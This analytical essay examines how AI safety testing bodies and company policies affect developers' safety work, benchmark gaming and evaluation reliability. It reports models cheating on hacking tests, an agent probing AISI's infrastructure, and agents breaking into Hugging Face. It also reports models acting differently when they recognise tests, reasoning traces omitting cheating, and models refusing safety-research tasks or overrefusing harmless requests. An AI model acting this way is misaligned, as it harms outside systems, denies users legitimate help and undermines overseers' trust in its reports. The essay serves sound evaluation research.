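The trial may also understate what a determined person could do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the group with the models never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the other hand, the trial gave them a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to find or build. The models were also out of date by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. The trial had ended in August 2025, and Anthropic had since released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

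Under the RSP, this kind of uncertainty favoured building safeguards, because Anthropic could meet its ASL-3 obligations without knowing whether a model was dangerous. Karnofsky says the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after activating ASL-3. If the rule had required proof of danger first, the classifiers would have been optional throughout that time.

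### The 2026 revision

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer commits Anthropic to pausing if it cannot make the risk acceptable. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its goals for safety work, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models but does not have to show that they meet a fixed standard.

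Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest, because Anthropic no longer faces such drastic consequences for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Critics such as thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, object that the company has abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund were alarmed at first and later took a more favourable view, but they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Karnofsky is probably right that removing the penalty makes honesty easier, but it also removes whatever pressure the threat of a pause put on the company to build protections in time.

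It is unclear how strong that pressure was. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. He thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews are enough to get work done. If so, even a testing body with no legal power might influence developers by setting public goals. But an outside body can't review an engineer's performance or overrule a product manager. The RSP shows how a standard can redirect work once a company's leaders have decided to take it seriously, but it provides little evidence about whether AISI or CAISI could make them do so.

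The Roadmap also has a measurement problem. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can easily understand such goals, but a company can launch a project or finish a report without making anything safer. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should be more informative.

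Anthropic also doesn't appear to have simply followed government testers when it revised its policy. Cybersecurity is a large part of CAISI's remit, yet Williams and Freund note that the new version removed references to cyber operations. This is weak evidence, because the old policy never treated cyber operations as a full category and Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for meeting its legal duties. The framework is clearly a response to new laws, but it documents the company's practices and doesn't show that Anthropic changed what its researchers do.

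### When governments test the safeguards

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of letting CAISI and AISI attack their safeguards. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, which led to engineering fixes and further training of its classifiers. Anthropic said one weakness the institutes found led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single fault.

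Unlike the RSP, these cases involve outside bodies, and they show most clearly that government testing has led to specific improvements. The companies' accounts of the fixes are probably accurate, since the institutes knew what they had reported. But a developer would want to fix a security flaw no matter who found it. The tests seem to have changed the work mainly by giving engineers information. A repair that takes a day is unlikely to draw many people away from other research. Anthropic's restructuring must have taken more effort, but the company did not say what its engineers would otherwise have done.

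Some of these weaknesses would plausibly have stayed open until an attacker found them if testers had not found them first. This is particularly plausible for biological misuse, where government testers may have specialist knowledge that a company lacks. Even if so, it would not show that developers strengthened their safeguards beforehand because they expected a test. Showing that would require comparing the safeguards of companies that expected such testing with those of companies that did not.

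### Talent across the wider field

Standards could also affect safety research outside the developers by drawing people into evaluation. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, one critic estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into a plan to build tests of dangerous abilities and use the results to trigger commitments by companies. The critic would have preferred to campaign for direct limits on AI development. Another participant thought the estimate was too high because many researchers had kept working on preventing or understanding misaligned AI. This participant also said that METR had moved away from the plan at least a year earlier.

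A METR employee replied that only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining, and that METR deliberately avoids hiring people away from other good work. A commenter then named 14 METR employees who had been part of the AI safety community for years and would probably have worked on something related. The first employee counted a few of them as technical safety researchers and described the others as recent students, policy staff or people without a full-time safety job. The employee conceded that an earlier version of the claim was overstated, but still denied that METR had greatly reduced the supply of technical researchers.

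METR and the critic were partly answering different questions. A person's last job shows whether METR took them from an existing project, but not what they would have done otherwise. A student who joins METR might instead have started work on oversight or interpretability a year later. The critic's 60% figure is a personal impression, and METR has an interest in a low number. The argument is also about independent researchers, so even a precise answer wouldn't show what happened inside the companies.

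### What data would settle the question

The most useful data would be the staff time and computing power that each developer devotes to each kind of safety work, from well before a standard changes until well after. Suppose two developers each have 100 safety researchers, 20 of whom work on biological safeguards. A new rule then applies only to the first developer. A year later, the first has 35 people on biological safeguards and the second has 28. The second developer added 8 people without the rule, which suggests that the first would have added 8 of its 15 anyway and that the rule led it to add the other 7.

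The total number of researchers also matters, because it shows whether the first developer took the 15 extra people on biological safeguards from its other safety work. If it still has 100 researchers, its other safety work has shrunk from 80 people to 65. If it now has 130, that work has grown to 95.

Real comparisons would be harder. The measurements would have to start before anyone expected the rule, since Anthropic was building its ASL-3 safeguards at least seven months before it activated them. Companies also copy each other, so a developer that the rule doesn't cover might respond to it too, making the effect look smaller than it is. Developers' work can also shape the rules. Karnofsky observes that regulators can much more easily require what developers already do, so a new rule and the matching research might appear together even if the research came first.

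Developers could also relabel existing projects to suit a standard, so an auditor would need to set the categories in advance and check them against the work people did. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. If Anthropic published the results, outsiders would have some of the figures they need. Anthropic could use its own records since 2023 to answer the narrower question of whether security staff left general work to protect model weights as ASL-3 approached, and whether any of them went back after February 2026.

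## Do developers or their models game the tests?

A developer can game a test by choosing which version of a model to submit or by training the model on the test's questions. A model can also find a shortcut by itself during the test. Its developer may not want this or know about it, so evidence that a model cheated doesn't show that its developer intended it to.

The best evidence on whether developers game tests comes from rankings of general ability. A high rank wins customers and press coverage, so a developer has more to gain from it than from a good result in a voluntary safety test. Gaming may therefore be less common in safety testing than in those rankings.

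### Private entries in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with a method similar to chess ratings, so a model gets more credit for beating a strong opponent. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64% of their contests.

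Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled contests from the site in early 2025 and looked for unreleased models that developers were testing under aliases. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate ranking for models that handle images. A developer could test many versions at once and publish only the score of the one it preferred.

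Publishing only the best score exaggerates a model's strength even if all the versions are equally good, because some of them get lucky votes. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the gap is within the normal margin of error, but a developer that can hide its worse scores benefits from this kind of error. The margins of about 21 points either way imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the better of two identical copies would on average score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22.

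LMArena's better argument is that the error shrinks as people keep voting after the release. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimate a much larger gain, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Both figures come from a simulation and depend on how widely the simulated versions vary, a spread that LMArena says Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily.

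Real versions of a model also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine other models between them. LMArena sees no harm in entering several versions, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the version that scores highest on the Arena is also better elsewhere.

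A training experiment by Singh and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. They trained models on a fixed amount of data and raised the share that came from the Arena from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models gained little on other tasks. LMArena points out that a language model, not the public, judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure what any developer gained in the real ranking. It does suggest that a developer can train for the Arena's style of question without making its model much better in general. Private entries also give developers prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three.

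Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and LMArena is defending its own product. They agree that developers tested many versions privately but disagree about whether every developer had the same opportunity. LMArena says that it published its rules in March 2024, that any developer could submit private versions, and that it helped Cohere test nine models. Comparing several candidates before a release is ordinary engineering, so Meta's testing of 27 versions doesn't prove that it set out to mislead anyone.

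The Llama 4 launch is harder to defend because, as Simon Willison noted on his weblog, the model that topped the ranking was not the one Meta released. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, but that rule evidently didn't prevent this. Its leaderboard policy of September 2025 repeats the rule. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena also planned to label the score "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes.

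If a developer could run a safety test privately, it could choose a favourable version for the test in the same way, and the formula for repeated attempts would also apply. There seems to be no comparable public count of private safety runs.

### Leaked answers in a coding test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and software checks whether the fix works. Developers long used the results to advertise their models' coding ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks required particular details of the original fix and rejected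 other fixes that worked.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some problems, which suggests that the models had seen the answers in training. This makes the test's faults worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a check that a good programmer would fail. If the 82 faulty problems are impossible to solve without having seen the answers, a model could score above about 84% only by remembering some of them.

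A test can end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating. The test's problems come from public code that many developers use for training, and it is difficult to remove every copy of a test from a huge collection of text. But developers also have little commercial reason to search hard for leaked answers that improve their scores. The audit can't show whether a developer copied the test into its training data or failed to keep it out.

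OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that test too. Its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. OpenAI says it needs accurate measurements of ability to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It also says flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases and affect research priorities. Developers rarely say openly that measurement errors can change what they work on.

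In a test of dangerous capabilities, leaked answers would make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, while checks that reject working solutions would make it look less capable and so safer. A developer that wants to release a model quickly therefore has more reason to look for leaked answers than for faulty checks.

### What goes into a safety score

A developer can also raise a model's safety score with real changes that do little to reduce danger. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

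Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four researchers work at AISI. They used a method from educational testing that estimates, for each question, the probability that a model gives the answer the benchmark rewards:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is how strongly the model has the property that the benchmark measures, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of giving the rewarded answer. If a is 1 and b is two units below θ, the chance rises to about 88%. Researchers can use this method to compare models on a common scale even if the models answered different questions.

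A single number for each model explained only 47% of the differences in results on the eight benchmarks, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure one property called safety. Three numbers explained 77%, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so a model that refuses many harmful requests is no more likely than another to give true answers.

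Models that refused more harmful requests in benchmarks also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Both were negatively correlated, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless questions that look harmful.

A simple average of the eight benchmarks would reward this. Five of them test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and only one, OR-Bench-Hard, directly tests whether it refuses harmless ones. Suppose a developer makes a model more cautious about everything, so that it gains 10 points on each of the five and loses 20 on OR-Bench-Hard. If the other two scores stay the same, the average rises by (5 × 10 − 20) / 8 = 3.75 points, even though the model may now refuse to tell a nurse which drugs are dangerous together.

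Fonseca Rivera and colleagues inferred this possibility from differences between models and did not observe any developer doing it on purpose. Customers also dislike a model that refuses reasonable requests, so commercial pressure limits how overcautious a developer would make its model. The risk is probably greatest when a developer reports the refusal benchmarks without the one that tests for overcaution.

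Even a single benchmark may combine tests that measure different things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM Safety, a public ranking that averages five sets of tests. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Google. Four of the five sets seem to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of these, the average model passes 92% to 94% of the questions, so the results barely separate one model from another. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average is 67%.

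Stewart and colleagues hid some of the results of 81 models on HarmBench and tried to predict them from the rest. When they used one ability per model, their best prediction gave the actual result a probability of about 72% on a typical question. Using three abilities, one for each type of request, raised this to about 77%. The three types are direct requests for something harmful, harmful requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

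Copyright accounts for 100 of the 398 questions analysed. A developer that raised its model's pass rate on those from 50% to 90% would raise its overall score by about 10 points, without making the model any less willing to explain how to build a weapon. Copyright is a legitimate concern, but a testing body that used the overall score as evidence about catastrophic misuse would be crediting the developer for unrelated work.

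Stewart and colleagues also looked for questions on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differed despite having the same overall tendency to refuse. A company's models should do unexpectedly well on any particular questions they were trained on. A few questions showed such differences, but most of these disappeared when the comparison matched models on the same type of request. This gives little support to the idea that either company tuned its models to individual questions. However, the comparison included only 32 models and couldn't detect tuning that both companies had done equally.

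Most safety benchmarks also don't account for how often a danger arises or how bad it would be. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). Of these, 170 test only for risks the designers had defined in advance, and 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

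To show why this matters, Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of harmful requests that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. It refused 97.8% of the test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Requests about self-harm made up 0.05% of real conversations and sexual requests 5.93%. By this formula, the model would give a harmful answer about self-harm about once in 91,000 requests and a harmful sexual answer about once in 110. (For sexual content, Yu and colleagues print a lower figure that doesn't match their formula.)

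One extra percentage point of refusals would therefore prevent about 120 times as many harmful answers for sexual content as for self-harm, but a simple average counts both equally. Frequency alone would also be a bad guide, because an answer that encourages self-harm can lead to a death. A developer that is trying to raise the average has no reason to consider frequency or severity, and will tend to work on whichever category is easiest to improve.

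### Models that break the rules

AISI tests hacking ability by asking a model to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The model is supposed to break into certain systems and leave others alone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts a model as cheating when it takes a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or prohibited by the rules. AISI uses the word without implying that the model intends to deceive anyone.

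All five models that AISI analysed tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. Another language model read the full record of each run and marked the attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

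These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and they are minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some. AISI staff read the records of its published evaluations by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the results. The 95% margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about 3 percentage points either way if the runs are independent. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the differences among OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

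AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. It concluded that the details of a developer's training methods matter a great deal. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to establish it. If AISI is right, developers may be unintentionally causing some of this behaviour through reward hacking in training.

Developers have little reason to want their models to cheat on this test. A model that finds more flags looks more dangerous, which could delay its release or require more expensive safeguards. A developer that wanted to game AISI's hacking tests would try to make its model find fewer flags.

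The difficulty of the tasks explains part of the behaviour. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, leaving no permitted solution. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's view that near-impossible tasks push models towards "transgressive" solutions. Yet in some runs the agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

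American government testers have found similar behaviour. NIST reports that CAISI used an automated tool to search the records of its past agent tests, then had people check the successful cases the tool found. In some, the model had obtained the solution instead of working it out, and in others it had exploited how the test awarded points. NIST also cites an earlier METR finding that models modified the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. Agents have more opportunities for this than chatbots because they can run programs and sometimes use the internet.

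Cheating can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder says they were looking for the solution to a benchmark, but METR's investigation concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

### How to score a run with cheating

When a model reaches the goal by cheating, the tester has to decide how to count that run. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 runs honestly, completes 10 by cheating and fails the other 50. Its success rate is 50% if the tester counts the cheating runs as successes, 40% if it counts them as failures, and 44% if it leaves them out.

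Testers can reasonably count a run in which the model cheated as a success, count it as a failure, or leave it out, depending on their purpose. Someone who wants to know what the model might achieve for an attacker may want to count cheating as success, because an attacker has no rules to enforce. That makes sense only if the shortcut would also exist in a real target. If the model just found the answer key on the tester's computer, it hasn't shown that it has the skill being tested. Counting the run as a failure could still be wrong, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Leaving these runs out avoids both errors only if the model cheats as often on tasks it can solve as on tasks it can't.

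METR's main measure of agents, the 50% time horizon, is very sensitive to how cheating is scored. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If a model's success rate fell by 10 percentage points each time task length doubled, rescoring 10% of all runs from success to failure would halve its time horizon. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol that differ in how they score cheating, and did not consider the results robust. AISI cites this evaluation as one that cheating significantly affected.

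If a rule required stricter protections at a certain time horizon, a model could fall above or below the threshold depending on how testers scored cheating. The developer would favour counting cheating as failure, because that makes its model look least capable. Under that method, a model that cheats more looks less dangerous, so the developer would have less reason to train the cheating out. A tester could avoid this by reporting the cheating rate as a separate safety result, as AISI now does.

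### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make tests of how a model tends to behave too reassuring. Suppose testers run a model 100 times and see no misbehaviour. If the runs are independent and the model behaves the same way in ordinary use, the testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 3% of cases. But if the model recognised 80 of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 20 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper limit rises to about 14%.

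Testers usually don't know how many runs to discount, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. A model may also recognise a test and behave the same as it otherwise would. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to compare how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested with how it behaves when it doesn't, and the second condition is hard to create.

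An AISI experiment from April 2026 suggests how hard it is to keep an agent from learning who is testing it. A test environment contains many traces of the people who built it. AISI's engineers put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on the institute's research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who its human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment did not test whether an agent would behave better after finding these things out.

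Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied the change in behaviour by inducing it. In a hidden instruction, they told models that an evaluation was under way and that they should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the extra caution applied to every question, and in others only to certain ones. They then checked whether each model's pattern of answers was plausible for a model with its overall score. A model that refuses subtle harmful requests but agrees to blatant ones, for example, produces an unlikely pattern.

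In every version of the experiment where the caution applied only to certain questions, this check caught at least 80% of runs. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared each model with its own earlier results, they caught 94% to 97% of all the altered runs. The method needs only the model's outputs, so outside testers could use it. The models were following a simple instruction, though, and the researchers warn that models trained to behave this way might be harder to catch.

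The pattern check also raises false alarms, because the researchers set it to flag 10% of genuine models. If one model in 20 behaved differently under test and the check caught 90% of those, only about a third of its warnings would be correct. A warning is therefore a good enough reason to examine a model more closely, but not to accuse its developer of submitting a misleading model.

Evaluation awareness may also affect AISI's cheating results. A task to find a hidden flag is obviously an exercise, and a model might treat its rules more casually than a real employer's. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often said that the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding. So the rates of 7.8% to 14.1% aren't reliable estimates of how often the same models break rules in ordinary work, which could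 be more or less often.

### Does the resulting work make models safer?

Cheating and evaluation awareness give developers reasons to build more realistic tests, review transcripts, study models' internals and keep models' written reasoning readable. Testing bodies do some of this work themselves, and it is unclear how much of the rest developers would have done anyway. Each kind of work can make a test more believable, but some kinds improve safety more than others.

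A realistic test makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no case of sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with safety research tasks. A refusal doesn't show what the model would have done if it had agreed, so the test left the question of sabotage partly open. Refusals are also a practical problem for a developer that wants to use its models for safety research, and asking the models about sabotage might not have revealed them.

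AISI and CAISI read transcripts to make sure that their scores measure the right thing, but a company can use the same kind of monitoring to catch a model that exceeds its authority while doing real work. Transcript review is therefore one of the clearer cases where work to make a test credible could also protect people. However, AISI says that checking for cheating slows down reliable results, and it worries that faster release schedules will leave evaluators too little time for it.

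The benefit depends on how the developer uses the warnings. The model may become safer if the developer investigates why it breaks rules and changes the training that caused the behavior. But if the developer simply rewards the model for getting past the monitor, it is training the model to pass another test.

Research on a model's internals could show whether it behaves well because it has recognised a test or would do so anyway, and no other method addresses that difference so directly. It could also help developers find the cause of a problem instead of suppressing one symptom at a time. But Ulurmak and Kurban conclude from their survey that many explanations of how safety training works inside a model remain hypotheses tied to particular models and experiments. They recommend validating any internal indicator before using it to measure safety. If a testing body accepted such an indicator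 too early, it would encourage developers to design their models to score well on it.

Keeping written reasoning readable helps testers see what a model considered before it acted, and helps the company supervise the model after release. AISI's results show the limits of readable reasoning. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of the cases where it cheated. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, because it decides how much to write at each step. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

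Some of these gaps result from developers' choices. A model that writes less reasoning is probably faster and cheaper to run, so a developer has to weigh that saving against a fuller record. AISI also had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it didn't have full access to what they had written. A standard that gave credit for complete, readable reasoning would give developers a reason to preserve and share it. But the reasoning is useful evidence only as long as it reflects what the model is doing, and a developer that trained its model to write reassuring reasoning would destroy that evidence.

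AISI thinks a more fundamental fix would be to train models not to cheat. That would improve safety directly, because not cheating also matters when a model manages a company's computers or helps with safety research, where a false success can be hard to spot. AISI also notes that researchers reported this kind of cheating in frontier models more than a year earlier, and the newer models still do it. A developer can easily train a model to stop using the shortcuts that testers have found. Testers can only learn whether the model has become more honest by giving it tasks with shortcuts it has never seen.

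## Which safety work do the tests leave uncounted, and would safety cases count it?

Most testing bodies examine what a nearly finished model says and does. Six kinds of safety work earn little credit from such tests: research on model internals, alignment theory, evidence about how the developer trained the model, the safety of models that only employees use, the company's working practices, and research on slow social harms. This is sometimes because testers lack access to the evidence, sometimes because there is no accepted test, and sometimes because the subject falls outside the testing body's mandate. Developers do some of this work anyway, and nobody has measured whether outside testing has reduced the amount they do.

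### Why this work earns so little credit

Access is the first problem for research on model internals, since many testers see only outputs. OpenAI removed part of this obstacle in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though they will also publish them. Even with this access, Goodfire can't produce a result that a testing body would know how to score, because nobody has agreed which internal measurement would show that a model is safe.

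Alignment theory tries to work out, by mathematics or careful argument, which ways of training and supervising an AI system would make it do what its designers intend. This work goes uncounted because there is no accepted test for it, and more access would not change that. A proof holds only under its assumptions, and someone has to establish that a real model satisfies them. Anthropic, in its sketches of safety arguments, says that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. But testers can still use a theorem to decide what to measure. If researchers proved that a monitor catches all sabotage by any model that can't tell decoy tasks from real ones, testers could check whether a particular model can tell them apart.

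Tests leave out evidence about training mostly because testers lack access to it. A tester who reads a model's honest-looking reasoning can't tell whether the developer rewarded the model for being honest or for looking honest, but the developer's records could show which. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. An auditor could check whether a company had followed this advice by reading the training code, but not by testing only the finished model.

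Models that only employees use often fall outside the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with Californian and European law, covers models the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A test just before a public release can't prevent an accident that happens earlier, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation. Illinois will at least collect summaries of companies' own assessments of internal use. A testing body with a wider mandate would still need access, because only the company knows which models its staff are using and what those models can reach.

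Working practices also go uncounted mainly because most testing bodies have a mandate to assess models, not companies. David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit. He argued in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that the company's problem is its culture, not a missing rule, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he thinks OpenAI fixes safety problems only when they emerge, and that AI companies should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson saw many launches from the inside, but his is one account. A testing body couldn't score culture, but it could check how quickly staff respond to alerts, or whether anyone with the power to stop a launch has ever used it.

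Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because, they argue, risk comes from the interaction of AI systems, computing hardware and governance, and harm can occur even if a company never releases the model. An auditor who carefully tests one component and then draws a conclusion about the company makes what they call an abstraction error.

Slow social harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, fall outside the focus of CAISI, which concentrates on national security. They are also hard to test for. Dependence may develop over months of conversation, which no one can reproduce in the days before a release. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine such harms as one of four categories, alongside deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. The EU Code already covers some of these harms under harmful manipulation.

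Developers can also leave social harms out of tests that they design themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new vulnerabilities in two models it had published for download. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomed the contest but noted that it did not emphasise familiar concerns such as misinformation and harmful attachments to chatbots. A contest for new flaws is reasonable, since researchers gain little from reporting old ones again. But the contest gave nobody a reason to check whether OpenAI had dealt with the known problems, which Weedon found unclear.

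### Does a high bar for evidence favour inaction?

A testing body could credit only what it can measure well and wait for the science of everything else to improve. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments that take this approach will systematically neglect some risks. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object to demanding strong evidence before acting, when the industry that would face regulation produces or funds so much of it.

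Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from it. Companies also do much of the published research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. This measure of influence is very broad, since it counts a single old grant the same as a current salary.

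Some of the bias would exist even if every company were completely open. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hateful statements about a group of people, and can easily check whether the training worked. Models trained this way still show subtler prejudice in their word choices and associations, which is harder to detect. There is no data on dangers that have never materialised. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986 helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings.

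Waiting for more evidence may not help a regulator when companies choose which results to publish. Suppose a harm is real and 20 studies test for it, each with a 60% chance of finding it. On average, 12 will find it and 8 will not. If companies publish all 8 studies that missed the harm and only 3 that found it, then 3 of the 11 published studies, or 27%, will have found the harm. With ten times as many studies and the same publication habits, the figure would still be 27%, so a regulator waiting for most published studies to find the harm would never reach that threshold.

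*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* bases its remedy on a distinction between substantive regulation, which restricts what companies may do, and process regulation, which makes them document and disclose it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a required nutrition label is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information and usually cost companies less. In the invented case, if the law made companies register every study before starting it, the regulator would know that nine results were missing.

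Casper and colleagues' argument is persuasive about disclosure but weaker elsewhere. They place quotations from opponents of AI regulation beside strikingly similar ones from old debates over tobacco and climate change, but a request for more evidence can be a delaying tactic in one debate and good advice in another. They also criticise a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, because five of its seventeen authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the article. Researchers who build careers on studying catastrophic risks may also have an incentive to find them.

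The disagreement is narrower than it looks. In the 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence of risk when a policy is "highly committal", a description that hardly fits a duty to report information. The California report, which Bommasani also helped write, accepts a broad range of evidence and recommends policies that generate it, such as systems for reporting accidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues could accept most of this.

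Testing bodies still have good reason to demand evidence that outsiders can check, because regulators can't enforce a requirement without a way to tell whether developers have met it. If a law required developers to "invest adequately in alignment theory", a regulator would struggle to prove that any company had broken it. A testing body that gave credit for such work would reward the developer that described its research most impressively. Checkable evidence also helps a developer that has done the work distinguish itself from a competitor that only claims to have done it. The California report calls its approach "trust but verify" and recommends clear standards for what companies must publish, along with ways for independent experts to confirm their safety claims.

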